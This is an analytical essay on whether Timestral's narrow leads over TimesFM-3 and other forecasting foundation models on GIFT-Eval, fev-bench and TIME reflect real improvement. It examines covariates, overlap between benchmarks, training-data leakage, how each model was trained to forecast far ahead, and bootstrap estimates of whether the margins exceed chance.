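Shchur and colleagues designed fev-bench around cases where a forecast can use covariates, which are data other than the past values of the series being forecast. For example, a shop knows the date of a planned promotion in advance, and a forecast that ignores it will probably be wrong that week. The model receives covariates in 46 of the 100 tasks. In 30 tasks they include series whose future values are known, in 24 they include series known only up to the forecast cutoff, and in 19 they include fixed facts about each series, such as a shop's location. Some tasks have more than one kind.

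On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, Chronos-2 had an SQL skill score of 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without, which means covariates reduced its error by about 10%. They reduced the error of TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, by about 13%. Forecasting several related targets together reduced the error of Chronos-2 by only about 1% on the 35 tasks where that was possible.

These gains are large compared with the differences at the top of the leaderboard. A 10% reduction in error on 42 of the 100 tasks lowers the overall error by about 4.5%, while Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 is 2.7%. *Timestral* describes a model that can use both past-only and known-future covariates, so the model's fev-bench score partly reflects an ability that doesn't affect its scores on the other two benchmarks.

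Each fev-bench dataset has one forecast horizon at a given frequency. Datasets from forecasting competitions use the competition's horizon, and other hourly datasets usually use 24 or 168 steps. Datasets with fewer than 10 series have up to 20 test windows, those with 10 to 2,000 series have up to 10, and larger ones have one. Each task on Walmart's M5 sales data has 30,490 series and therefore one window, so the daily M5 result depends on a single 28-day period.

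The German electricity price task is at the other end, with one series of 52,416 hourly prices, or six years. The model receives the price history up to a cutoff and two covariates that are available in advance: forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. It then predicts the next 24 hourly prices. It does this at 20 cutoffs, for a total of 480 predicted prices. The SQL over those hours gives one of the 100 error ratios behind the skill score. Prices are usually low when wind is strong, so a model that uses the wind forecast has a clear advantage over one that uses only past prices.

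TIME contains the same German prices, along with those of the four other markets in the collection. Its version has no covariates and a much longer test period of 15 weeks, or 2,520 hours. It combines the five markets into one dataset and tests models at three horizons, which makes three tasks, while fev-bench has one task per market. So a model could be the best at forecasting German prices on one benchmark and mediocre on the other.

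fev-bench has many energy, retail and cloud tasks and few from nature or transport. Shchur and colleagues checked whether this matters by giving each field the same total weight, and then each group of frequencies. The order of the models hardly changed, and Chronos-2 stayed first. Small gaps did move, however. With equal task weights, Toto 1.0 had 1.5% less error than FlowState, a model from IBM. With equal frequency weights, it had 0.6% more. That shift of about 2% is as large as Timestral's fev-bench lead over t0-gamma, although the check predates both models.

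The benchmark leaves out data with more than one reading per minute, which GIFT-Eval includes. It also has few tasks that differ only in their horizon, so it is poorly suited to measuring how quickly a model's accuracy declines as it forecasts further ahead.

### Old data, stalled progress and missing covariates

Qiao and colleagues criticize fev-bench as well as GIFT-Eval for using old data. Public datasets that have circulated for years have probably ended up in the training data of many models, and they can be hard to recognize because different collections use different names for them. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods, cites a count in which only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data.

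Shchur and colleagues reply to this in the revised version of their paper. They accept that fev-bench consists of existing public data, but point out that earlier evaluations of pretrained models made little or no use of 40 of its 96 datasets. They also argue that TIME's data won't stay fresh, because they are public too and developers can now train on them. TIME will then depend on developers' honesty, as the older benchmarks do. I find this convincing about the future, but for a model released within months of TIME, the newer data still offer some protection, because fewer training collections will have included them.

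The second complaint is that progress on older benchmarks has stalled. Qiao and colleagues observed that improvements on GIFT-Eval were getting smaller, which makes it harder to tell whether a better score reflects a better model, noise, or a model that suits the quirks of the data. The scores since then don't support a plateau. Between TimesFM 2.5 in September 2025 and Timestral in October 2026, the best published MASE among these models fell by 6.7% on GIFT-Eval (from 0.705 to 0.6575) and by 6.4% on TIME (from 0.669 to 0.6262).

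The similar pace is also mild evidence against the worry behind the complaint. If developers had mainly been learning the peculiarities of GIFT-Eval, progress there would probably have been faster than on TIME. Qiao and colleagues themselves found that newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos beat their predecessors on the fresh data, and took this as a sign that the improvements were real.

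The fev-bench paper mainly criticizes other general benchmarks for ignoring covariates. GIFT-Eval and TIME both do this, and the 10% gain for Chronos-2 shows that it matters. TIME treats every variable as a forecast target, and when a source came with extra information, as the electricity prices did, its builders usually removed it. A benchmark without covariates is still useful because it measures how well a model forecasts from history alone, which is all that many users have. But a retailer or power trader should give the fev-bench result more weight.

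Shchur and colleagues also object to using the same data at several horizons, because the tasks are correlated and add little. The objection applies to the electricity transformer data in GIFT-Eval and, although they don't say so, to the ocean data in TIME. Forecasting parking four hours ahead is a different problem from forecasting it a week ahead, but TIME's three parking tasks share one test week, and a model that handles Singapore's car parks well at one horizon will probably do so at the others.

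### Datasets that appear on more than one benchmark

*Timestral* reports first place on all three benchmarks, which sounds like three separate confirmations. But GIFT-Eval and fev-bench have ten datasets in common:

| Dataset | Content | Tasks in GIFT-Eval | Tasks in fev-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETT | two power transformers | 16 | 4 |
| Solar | solar power output | 8 | 2 |
| Loop Seattle | road traffic | 7 | 3 |
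| Jena Weather | weather readings | 7 | 3 |
| BizITObs L2C | business computer systems | 6 | 2 |
| M-DENSE | road traffic | 4 | 2 |
| SZ Taxi | taxi traffic | 4 | 2 |
| Hierarchical Sales | product sales | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital | monthly hospital data | 1 | 1 |
| Restaurant | restaurant visitors | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 56 of 97 | 22 of 100 |

The overlap affects GIFT-Eval far more than fev-bench. Over half of GIFT-Eval's tasks, including all of its transport tasks, use data that also appear in fev-bench. The tasks differ, though. For example, the hourly transformer task has a horizon of 168 hours in fev-bench and horizons of 48, 480 and 720 hours in GIFT-Eval. Still, a model that forecasts these transformers or Seattle's traffic well improves its score on both benchmarks.

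TIME is the most independent of the three benchmarks. It shares no datasets with GIFT-Eval and only electricity prices with fev-bench, which account for three TIME tasks and five fev-bench tasks. The wins on TIME and fev-bench are therefore largely separate evidence. GIFT-Eval shares some data with fev-bench, although 78 fev-bench tasks use data absent from GIFT-Eval. The GIFT-Eval win therefore adds some evidence, but less than a third separate benchmark would. All three score models against the same seasonal naive baseline and combine tasks with a geometric mean, so any weakness in that method affects all of them.

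Aksu and colleagues published a large training collection alongside GIFT-Eval and checked that it contained none of GIFT-Eval's test data. But it does include daily M5 sales, Favorita store sales and the KDD Cup 2022 wind power data, all of which fev-bench uses for testing. A developer can therefore follow GIFT-Eval's rules and still train on some of the fev-bench test data. The declared training data of Salesforce's own Moirai 2.0 overlap with 28 of the 100 fev-bench tasks.

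### The builders and their own models

Each benchmark was built by people whose employers also develop forecasting models. Salesforce, which built GIFT-Eval, makes Moirai. Most of the fev-bench researchers worked at Amazon, which makes Chronos, and one has since moved to Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN-TS. Qiao and colleagues, who built TIME, disclose that two of them work at Datadog, which makes Toto. One of the two, Chenghao Liu, is a corresponding author of both the GIFT-Eval and TIME papers and joined Datadog after the work on TIME was complete.

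The companies supply data as well. Fifteen fev-bench tasks come from Datadog's monitoring of computer systems, and three come from Amazon's Redshift database servers.

The results show little sign of biased scoring. On TIME, Amazon's Chronos-2 came first among the original 12 models and Datadog's Toto came fourth. Chronos-2 also came first on Amazon's own benchmark, fev-bench, but its MASE was 7.6% lower than that of TimesFM 2.5 there, compared with only 1.0% lower on TIME.

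Covariates probably explain much of this difference. In Shchur and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's Chronos-2 was the only pretrained model that could use both past and known-future covariates, and TimesFM 2.5 ran without any. A benchmark's builders are more likely to influence results through their choice of tasks than through the scoring. Including covariates is easy to defend, since businesses do have this information, but it also favored Chronos-2, which already handled them well.

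For Timestral and TimesFM-3, this is less of a concern, because none of the three papers lists Mistral or Google among its authors' affiliations.

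## How the two models were built and whether they had seen the test data

Timestral-209M has 1 to 3% less error than TimesFM-3 and about two-thirds as many parameters, so its lead can't come from size. It could come from how each company trained its model to forecast far ahead, from how each model handles covariates, from the training data, or from overlap between the training and test data.

Both models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The software cuts a series into patches of 32 consecutive values and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network can process. Attention layers then update each token with information from other tokens, and a final step turns the results into quantile forecasts. Google's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, and Mistral's technical report, *Timestral*, give the dimensions:

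| | TimesFM-3 | Timestral-209M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 331 million | 209 million |
| Layers | 20 | 24 |
| Numbers per token | 1,280 | 768 |
| Time steps per input patch | 32 | 32 |
| Time steps per forecast patch | 64 | 32 |
| Quantiles | 9 | 21 |
| Attention between different series | alternates with attention over time | in every fourth layer |

Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion data points, while Mistral's report gives no comparable figure for Timestral. The last part of Timestral's training used series of up to 32,768 values, or about three years and nine months of hourly data. Timestral forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass, enough for GIFT-Eval's 30-day hourly tasks (720 steps). TimesFM-3 also forecasts in a single pass, as Jain and Sen emphasize.

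Timestral receives no dates or sampling frequency. Unless the user adds calendar information as a covariate, only the values indicate that a series is hourly or that a weekend is coming.

### Learning to forecast many steps ahead

In a causal model, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. This makes training efficient, because one pass over a long series produces a forecast from every position. But early causal models predicted only the next patch. To forecast 720 hours in patches of 32, such a model has to use its own predictions as input. The 23rd patch then depends on 22 earlier forecasts, and their errors can accumulate.

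*TiRex* (2025) introduced contiguous patch masking to reduce this problem. The idea is to hide runs of consecutive patches during training, so that the model learns to forecast across a gap. *HART* (2026), which describes another forecasting model, gives the procedure in detail. For each training series, the software:

1. draws a random group length and a random masking probability, each up to a set maximum;
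2. divides the series into groups of that many patches;
3. hides each group with the chosen probability, independently of the others;
4. puts placeholders where the hidden patches were and scores the model's forecasts of both hidden and visible patches.

To make a forecast, the model takes input with placeholders across the whole horizon, the same form as in training, and predicts all of it at once. If the maximum masking probability were 50%, training would hide about a quarter of the data on average. TimesFM-3 also uses this kind of masking, although Google's settings may differ from those in *HART*.

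The drawback is that a hidden patch stays hidden for every later forecast in the same training series. Suppose a series has seven patches, and the software hides patches 3, 5 and 6. The model must forecast patch 4 from patches 1 and 2, which is useful practice at looking two patches ahead. It must then forecast patches 5 to 7 without patch 3, although anyone making that forecast in real life would already have that data. If patch 3 contained a sales peak that returns in patch 7, the model must forecast the second peak without seeing the first, which is the best evidence for it.

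The loss grows with the horizon. Training a model to forecast 23 patches ahead requires hiding the 22 patches in between, which contain 704 values, or 29 days of hourly data.

Mistral's alternative, Decoupled Horizon Forecasting, uses two sets of tokens. Context tokens hold the observed values of all seven patches. Forecast tokens mark the patches to predict, and the software groups them into blocks of random length. In this example, the blocks are patch 2, patches 3 and 4, and patches 5 to 7. The forecast tokens all start as copies of one learned token and differ only in position.

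Each forecast token can use the context tokens from before its block, along with itself and any earlier forecast tokens in the block. Context tokens never use forecast tokens, so the network processes the history once and every block shares the result. The horizons in this example are the same under both methods, but the available history differs:

| Patch to forecast | Patches ahead | History with masking | History in Timestral |
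| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The price is roughly twice as many tokens during training, since nearly every patch needs both a context token and a forecast token.

Mistral also points out that, with masking, a sensor outage that covers a whole patch produces the same placeholder as a patch to be forecast. Timestral marks each missing value individually and uses a separate kind of token for forecasts, so Mistral can include realistic outages of any length in the training data without changing how far ahead the model is trained to forecast.

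These differences apply only to training, since both models have the full history up to the cutoff when a user runs them. Decoupled Horizon Forecasting can therefore help only if training on complete histories produces better parameters. That is plausible, particularly for long horizons, but masking might also help, because a model trained with large gaps may rely less on any single stretch of data. An experiment is needed to show which effect is larger.

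### Covariates inform targets but not the reverse

Both models can use covariates with known future values, such as a wind forecast for predicting electricity prices. This creates a risk that the model will also see the "future" prices during training, when the software already has them.

Suppose Timestral is learning to forecast Tuesday's electricity price from data up to Monday. The wind forecast for Tuesday is available on Monday, so Mistral lets the wind tokens for the two days exchange information. If Tuesday's wind token could also use Tuesday's price, that price could reach Monday's wind token and, through it, the price forecast. The model would learn to copy the price, which works in training but fails when the price is unknown.

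Timestral lets information flow from covariates to targets but never from targets to covariates. Known-future covariates receive information only from each other. Information can also pass between targets, such as the prices in two neighboring markets, at the same point in time.

The model also represents past-only covariates, such as a machine's measured temperature, without using the targets. Mistral chose this restriction, which isn't needed to prevent leaks, so that a covariate's representation wouldn't depend on the series being forecast. In reality, targets often influence covariates too, as when a shop cuts prices because sales are weak. The restriction probably does little harm in such cases, because the sales tokens can still combine information about sales and prices.

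Mistral creates training tasks with covariates by taking examples that contain several related series and randomly turning some of the series into covariates. For example, a set of five series can become a task with three targets, one covariate whose values are known only for the past, and one whose future values are also known.

A few GIFT-Eval datasets include series that models are allowed to use as past-only covariates, and Timestral used them. Covariates may therefore have contributed a little to its score there, not only on fev-bench.

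### Synthetic data first, real data second

Mistral trained Timestral in two stages. The first, pretraining, used only synthetic data, with histories of up to 8,192 values. A much shorter second stage, post-training, used a mixture of real and synthetic data and extended the histories to 32,768 values.

The synthetic series combine trends, seasonal patterns and noise at various time scales. Some include sudden shifts in level, brief events or changes in general behavior, and some consist of whole-number counts, like sales data. Mistral also generated groups of series linked by linear and nonlinear formulas, which give the model training examples with covariates.

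Why would invented data teach a model to forecast real sales? *Timestral* explains this with Bayesian statistics. Many different processes could have produced a given history, and a good forecast weighs them by how plausible they are:

$$p(\text{future}\mid\text{history})=\sum_{f}p(\text{future}\mid\text{history},f)\;p(f\mid\text{history})$$

Here $f$ stands for one possible process, such as "steady growth with weekly cycles". The report uses an integral instead of a sum because there are infinitely many processes. The network learns from a very large number of examples which continuations tend to follow which histories, without ever calculating this sum, so the mix of training data determines how much weight each process gets in its forecasts.

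For example, suppose a series has risen from 100 to 110. In three-quarters of the training series with this history, the rise continues to 120, and in the rest it stops at 110. A model trained with the quantile loss would learn to forecast a median of 120 and a 0.1 quantile of 110. If the company had generated more series that stop, so that they made up 60% of these cases, the same architecture would learn to forecast a median of 110.

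Developers have relied more on synthetic data over time. It made up 10% of the training series for the first Chronos model, 20% for the first TimesFM, about a third for TiRex and 57.5% of the pretraining mix for Toto 2.0. Amazon trained a version of Chronos-2 on synthetic data alone, and it performed only slightly worse than the full model.

The way synthetic data is generated can greatly affect a model's forecasting accuracy. *Mix, Don't Pick* compared 11 families of synthetic data generators by training two small models from scratch with equal training budgets. The worst generator led to up to twice the forecasting error of the best. Which generators worked well depended on the model's architecture, but an equal mixture of all 11 matched or beat the best single generator for both models. Adding real data to the mixture gave the best results.

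### No experiment separates the causes

*Timestral* credits the model's accuracy to Decoupled Horizon Forecasting, the covariate design and the two-stage training. The report contains no ablations, the usual test of such a claim, in which the model is retrained with one part removed or replaced. Comparing the four Timestral sizes can't isolate the effect of each part either, because they all share the same design and training recipe. The lead over TimesFM-3 therefore can't yet be attributed to any one cause.

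Covariates can't account for Timestral's whole lead over TimesFM-3, because Timestral also has better published scores on TIME, which has no covariates.

Patch masking also doesn't explain most of the variation between models. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 both use it, but TimesFM-3's MASE on GIFT-Eval is 4.1% lower than that of the largest Toto 2.0 model. That difference is about three times Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3. Masking may still hold TimesFM-3 back.

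The training data look like the stronger explanation for Timestral's lead. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of a different model, a standard transformer that reached the top of GIFT-Eval's zero-shot rankings. The paper varies the model's size, training data and training techniques, and identifies the composition of the data as an essential factor, with real and synthetic data both contributing. If a standard design can lead the rankings with the right data, Timestral's lead of 1 to 3% doesn't require a better architecture. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that Decoupled Horizon Forecasting is unimportant.

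A direct test would train two copies of Timestral on identical data, one with Decoupled Horizon Forecasting and one with patch masking. Both copies should get the same amount of computation, since Decoupled Horizon Forecasting processes about twice as many tokens per series. If the advantage comes from complete histories, the difference should be largest on tasks with long horizons. Swapping the training data would be just as informative, but Google and Mistral would have to share their data.

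### What the companies disclose about their training data

A model can also score well because it was trained on the test data. If its training data include the test weeks of an electricity series, its parameters may partly encode what happened in those weeks. Even if they include only earlier data from that series, the model can learn patterns specific to that power grid, which gives it an advantage it wouldn't have on a new customer's data.

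Google's model card lists four sources for TimesFM-3:

- GiftEvalPretrain, the training collection that Salesforce published with GIFT-Eval, minus the datasets that overlap with fev-bench;
- Wikipedia page views up to November 2023;
- popular Google search queries from Google Trends up to the end of 2022;
- synthetic data and altered versions of existing data.

If the card is accurate, few overlaps with the fev-bench data should remain, so a corrected list of overlaps is a less likely reason for TimesFM-3's two different fev-bench scores.

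The card doesn't list the excluded datasets individually. It refers readers to "the paper" for details about the Wikipedia and Google Trends data, but the paper it cites is the 2023 one on the first TimesFM.

In its technical report, Mistral doesn't name the real datasets it used in post-training, give their dates, or discuss whether they overlap with the three benchmarks. Pretraining on synthetic data protects against leakage because series generated by a formula don't contain real measurements, but post-training on real data lacks that protection. Although post-training is short, it comes last, and a small amount of highly relevant data could affect the results when the margins are this narrow.

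There is no sign that Mistral trained on test data, but readers have no list of its training data to check for overlaps, as they do for Google's model.

Overlap can also be indirect. *Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) warns about patterns that affect many series at once. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia page views from spring 2020 could learn that many human activities changed abruptly that March. It might then do unusually well on restaurant visits from the same months, even without training on restaurant data. Removing datasets by name doesn't prevent this, but cutoff dates help. TimesFM-3's Wikipedia and Google Trends data end before 2024, so they can't reveal anything about the 2025 Singapore car park data in TIME's tests.

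### How the benchmarks handle overlap

GIFT-Eval gives entries labels such as "zero-shot" and "pretrained", and separately flags leakage of test data. The labels and flag don't change the scores, but readers can use them to filter the ranking. IBM Research, for example, described its FlowState-r1.1 as the leader in point forecasting among "zero-shot, replicable, models without data leakage". Mistral's October table gives FlowState-r1.1 a MASE of 0.7015, behind Chronos-2 at 0.6978, so FlowState-r1.1's lead probably depended on the filters.

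Mistral's comparison group also includes "pretrained" entries. First place in it therefore doesn't by itself show that Timestral had never seen GIFT-Eval's datasets.

On each fev-bench task where a model has declared overlap with its training data, Chronos-Bolt's result replaces the model's own. This keeps all 100 tasks in the average and removes any benefit from having seen the data, but it lowers the scores of models stronger than Chronos-Bolt and slightly raises those of weaker ones.

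Replaced scores would hurt Timestral considerably, because Chronos-Bolt's SQL skill is 38.89% against Timestral's 50.39%, which means 23% more error on average. If the gap on each affected task were about that size, ten replaced scores would raise Timestral's overall error by 2.1% and drop it just behind t0-gamma, and fourteen would put it behind TimesFM-3. *Timestral* doesn't mention any replaced scores, and Mistral's announcement mentions submissions to GIFT-Eval and TIME but not to fev-bench.

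The rule depends on developers' own declarations, so a company that says nothing keeps its full score. The fev-bench team defends this the same way it defends using old data, by arguing that every public benchmark ends up relying on developers' honesty. Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, so the alternative to trusting developers would be to keep the test data secret, which would make it much harder for others to reproduce the scores.

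Even a developer who declares its training data honestly could miss an overlap with the test data, for example because a set of traffic sensors appears under a different name in a larger collection. *Time Series Foundation Models* found no actual leakage in the studies it reviewed, but it did find that datasets used to train one model are often used to test another. Researchers also combine and rename datasets, and they don't always document which parts they used for training. Publishing the list of training datasets, as Google did, at least lets other people find such mistakes.

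TIME's fresh data are an unseen test only until a developer trains on them, deliberately or as part of a larger download. The TIME paper appeared in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, before either TimesFM-3 or Timestral was released. The training sources Google lists for TimesFM-3 make it unlikely that the model was trained on TIME's newest data, but it is unclear from Timestral's technical report whether Timestral was.

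Under MASE, Timestral's lead is smallest on GIFT-Eval, larger on TIME and largest on fev-bench. This is mildly reassuring, because if the lead came from real data that overlapped with the older benchmarks, it should be smallest on TIME.

Mistral could provide much stronger evidence by publishing Timestral's scores from the end of the synthetic stage. That version can't have memorized any real series, so if it already led TimesFM-3, leaked data could not explain the lead. If the lead appeared only after post-training, the list of real datasets would become the most important missing information.

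## Whether the margins exceed chance

Every benchmark is a sample of possible tasks. If Shchur and colleagues had picked a different hundred tasks for fev-bench, every model's average would have been slightly different. Even two equally good models would rarely tie on a particular set, because the mix of tasks affects which model wins. Timestral leads TimesFM-3 by 1 to 3% and t0-gamma by as little as 0.5%, so another reasonable choice of tasks might have eliminated those leads.

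### The paired bootstrap

The fev-bench team measures this kind of luck with two statistics that compare model $j$ directly with model $k$. The pairwise win rate is the share of the $R$ tasks on which $j$ has the lower error, with ties counting as half a win:

$$W_{jk} = \frac{\text{tasks won by } j + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tasks tied}}{R}$$

The pairwise skill score is the average reduction in error, where $E_{rj}$ is model $j$'s error on task $r$:

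$$S_{jk} = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{rk}}\right)^{1/R}$$

Timestral's pairwise skill score against TimesFM-3 on fev-bench is 2.7% under scaled quantile loss (SQL). This score uses TimesFM-3 as the baseline instead of the seasonal naive forecast.

The bootstrap then simulates choosing other tasks. The software draws 100 times at random from the benchmark's 100 tasks, putting each task back before the next draw, so some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all. It recalculates both statistics on this set and repeats this 1,000 times. For each statistic, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the interval for the skill score excludes 0, or the interval for the win rate excludes 50%, the lead is larger than chance in the choice of tasks would easily produce.

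Suppose model A's error divided by model B's is 0.90, 0.95, 1.02, 0.97 and 1.05 on five tasks. A wins three of the five and has 2.3% less error on average. One resample might contain the first task twice and omit the second, which raises A's advantage to 3.4%. Another might contain the second task once and the third and fifth twice each, which gives A 1.7% more error than B. With only five tasks, A's lead could easily be due to chance.

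The bootstrap is "paired" because each time a task is drawn, both models' errors on it are included. If a resample contains many hard tasks, both models score worse, but the ratio of their scores hardly changes. An interval around one model's score would mostly reflect how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so Shchur and colleagues report intervals only for pairs of models.

The fev-bench paper predates Timestral and TimesFM-3, but its results for earlier models give an idea of how large a lead has to be to be significant. Chronos-2 had 8% less error under SQL than TiRex, the next best model, a statistically significant difference according to the confidence intervals. TiRex had only 0.7% less error than TimesFM 2.5, and the paper concluded that neither was clearly better. Timestral's 2.7% lead over TimesFM-3 falls between these two margins.

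### No interval for Timestral

*Timestral* gives no confidence intervals for its leads, but its appendix charts pairwise win rates. In those charts, Timestral-209M beats every selected model on a majority of tasks, on both metrics of each benchmark.

Winning a majority of tasks is weak evidence that one model is better. When two equally good models are compared on 100 tasks, chance can move the win rate by up to about 10 points in either direction, so a model needs roughly 60 wins before the 95% confidence interval excludes 50%.

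Some developers do publish such tests. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, Prior Labs compares the model with its predecessor using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between two models by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favor the same model. Prior Labs also gives bootstrap intervals for another benchmark and warns readers not to trust the exact order of models where the intervals are wide.

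The same analysis could easily be done for Timestral, because fev-bench publishes its listed models' errors on each task. No one seems to have published it for Timestral and TimesFM-3. Even without it, one can work out how consistent Timestral's advantage would have to be to exceed chance.

### How consistent the advantage has to be

Take the logarithm of the two models' error ratio on each task. Let $d$ be the size of the average and $s$ the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratio varies between tasks. An $s$ of 6% means that on about two-thirds of the tasks, the ratio is within about 6% of its typical value. With $R$ independent tasks, a 95% interval is approximately $d \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{R}$, so it excludes zero only if

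$$s < \frac{d\sqrt{R}}{1.96}$$

On GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3's normalized MASE is 0.6668 and Timestral's is 0.6575, so $d$ is ln(0.6668 / 0.6575), or 1.40%. With 97 tasks, $s$ has to be below 1.40% × 9.85 / 1.96 ≈ 7.1%. The limits for all six metrics are:

| Largest $s$ at which the lead exceeds chance | Over t0-gamma | Over TimesFM-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GIFT-Eval, MASE | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | 6.7% | 10.8% |
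| TIME, MASE | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| TIME, CRPS | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| fev-bench, MASE | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| fev-bench, SQL | 9.9% | 14.2% |

The 0.003 lead over t0-gamma is the most likely to be due to chance. It exceeds chance only if the two models' errors are very strongly correlated across 97 varied tasks.

There are no published values of $s$ for these pairs, but one can estimate it for others. In September, The Forecasting Company used fev-bench's public scores to count how many tasks t0-beta won against each of several rivals. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, one can calculate $s$ from the win count and the average lead. For example, TimesFM-3 beat t0-beta on 75 of the 100 tasks, with an average lead of 3.9%. On a bell curve, 75% of values lie above zero when the average is 0.67 standard deviations above zero, so $s$ is about 3.9% / 0.67 ≈ 6%.

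| t0-beta against | Tasks won by t0-beta | Average log ratio | Implied $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-3 | 25 of 100 | 3.9%, for TimesFM-3 | 6% |
| Chronos-2 | 43 of 100 | 1.2%, for Chronos-2 | 7% |
| TiRex-2 | 56 of 100 | 2.1%, for t0-beta | 14% |
| TiRex | 68 of 100 | 7.4%, for t0-beta | 16% |

These are rough illustrations. If t0-beta had won 46 tasks against Chronos-2 instead of 43, the implied $s$ would be 12%. The bell curve also fits some pairs poorly. Against the largest Toto 2.0 model, t0-beta won only 46 tasks but had 4% less error on average, which is impossible if the log ratios follow a bell curve.

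The first row is probably the best guide, since it includes TimesFM-3 and compares two strong models that can both use covariates. With an $s$ of 6%, the 95% interval for Timestral's fev-bench lead over TimesFM-3 would run from 1.6% to 3.9% less error. With an $s$ of 16%, it would run from 0.4% more error to 5.7% less. So the lead probably exceeds chance.

On GIFT-Eval, if $s$ were 6%, the lead over TimesFM-3 under MASE would be just above chance, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.6%. The 0.003 lead over t0-gamma would not exceed chance at any value of $s$ in the table. These values come from SQL on fev-bench, and $s$ may be smaller on GIFT-Eval, where differences in how models use covariates matter less. But $s$ would have to be less than half the lowest estimate for the lead over t0-gamma to exceed chance.

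### When tasks are not independent

The calculation so far treats each task as independent evidence, but many GIFT-Eval tasks reuse the same data at another frequency or horizon. Salesforce says the benchmark contains 28 datasets, so each one supplies about three and a half tasks on average.

A standard formula gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. If $R$ tasks come in groups of $m$, and the log ratios within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, that number is

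$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{R}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks fall into groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same group, they provide about as much information as 39 independent tasks. If the tasks in each group are perfectly correlated, they provide as much as 24.

| GIFT-Eval tasks are worth | Limit on $s$, lead over t0-gamma | Limit on $s$, lead over TimesFM-3 |
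| --- | --- | --- |
| 97 independent tasks | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 39 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 3.5% |

At an $s$ of 6%, even moderate correlation makes the GIFT-Eval lead over TimesFM-3 compatible with chance. The fev-bench lead is harder to explain by chance. If its 100 tasks counted as only 60 independent ones, about the number of separate data sources, the limit on $s$ under SQL would fall from 14% to 11%.

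The fev-bench bootstrap draws tasks one by one, so it does not account for this problem and its intervals are somewhat too narrow. One solution is to draw whole datasets, with all their frequencies and horizons.

### Mean rank, win rate and average error

A model can win fewer tasks than another and still have less error overall, as t0-beta did against Toto 2.0. By The Forecasting Company's count, t0-beta won 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates but only 17 of the other 58. Its lower overall error presumably comes from winning by wide margins where covariates helped and losing by narrow ones elsewhere.

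Three models in the fev-bench paper come out in exactly opposite orders under the two rules:

| | Average win rate | Skill score (SQL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto 1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

The average win rate here is a model's win rate against all the others. Shchur and colleagues prove that it always gives the same order as mean rank, the measure Google used to announce TimesFM-3. With $M$ models and a mean rank of $\bar{r}$,

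$$W = 1-\frac{\bar{r}-1}{M-1}$$

Chronos-2's average win rate of 91.4% among 21 models corresponds to a mean rank of about 2.7. Elo ratings put the models in the same order as average win rates if every model runs on every task.

Mean rank also depends on which other models are compared. Suppose A narrowly beats B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. B's developer then adds two smaller versions of B that are slightly worse than B on every task but beat A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its mean rank becomes 2.00, while B's stays at 1.67, which puts B ahead. Leaderboards do contain model families like this, including five sizes of Toto 2.0 and now four of Timestral. The geometric mean avoids this problem because the ratio of A's error to B's doesn't depend on any third model.

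Winning a majority of tasks against every rival doesn't guarantee the best mean rank either. A model that beats each rival on 55% of tasks has a worse mean rank than a rival that loses to it but beats each of the others on 80%. Timestral's first places in average error therefore don't determine where it would rank on the scale Google used.

The best rule for a user depends on the consequences of errors. How often the model wins may matter most to someone who will run it on one typical dataset, but average error is the better guide for someone with many datasets, a few of which offer large gains.

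### A different choice of datasets

Shchur and colleagues warn that small gains can vanish or reverse after minor changes to a benchmark, citing *Cherry-picking in time series forecasting* (2025), a paper by Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues on how the choice of datasets can make a model look good. Researchers who choose their own test data can favor their model without intending to. Mistral didn't choose the tasks in the three benchmarks, so Timestral's results are less prone to this bias than a comparison on a few datasets picked by the developer.

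Rankings can shift even when nobody is trying to favor a model. fev-bench-mini is a set of 20 tasks selected to represent the full 100 in fev-bench. TabPFN-TS has 1.9% more error than TiRex under SQL on the full benchmark and ranks fourth by skill score, but on the mini version it has 7.4% less error and ranks second. TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 also swap places. Chronos-2 is first on both versions and most of the order stays the same, but differences of a few percent do not carry over from one to the other.

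Removing the ten tasks for which at least one model had declared overlapping training data was a milder change and had a smaller effect. The team left out Moirai 2.0 because it had too many such tasks. The order of the models stayed the same, but TiRex's lead over TimesFM 2.5 shrank from 0.4 points of skill to 0.1.

### Luck in training

The bootstrap treats each model as fixed, but training also involves chance, because the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random. If Mistral retrained Timestral with the same code and data, it would get slightly different parameters and scores.

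*Timestral* has no results from repeated training runs, so the variation in its scores between runs is unknown. Larger models in the Toto 2.0 family usually do better, but on TIME, the version with a billion parameters has 0.4% more error under CRPS than the version with 313 million (0.5446 against 0.5423). If variation between training runs is the reason, it could be about as large as Timestral's 0.5% lead over t0-gamma on GIFT-Eval.

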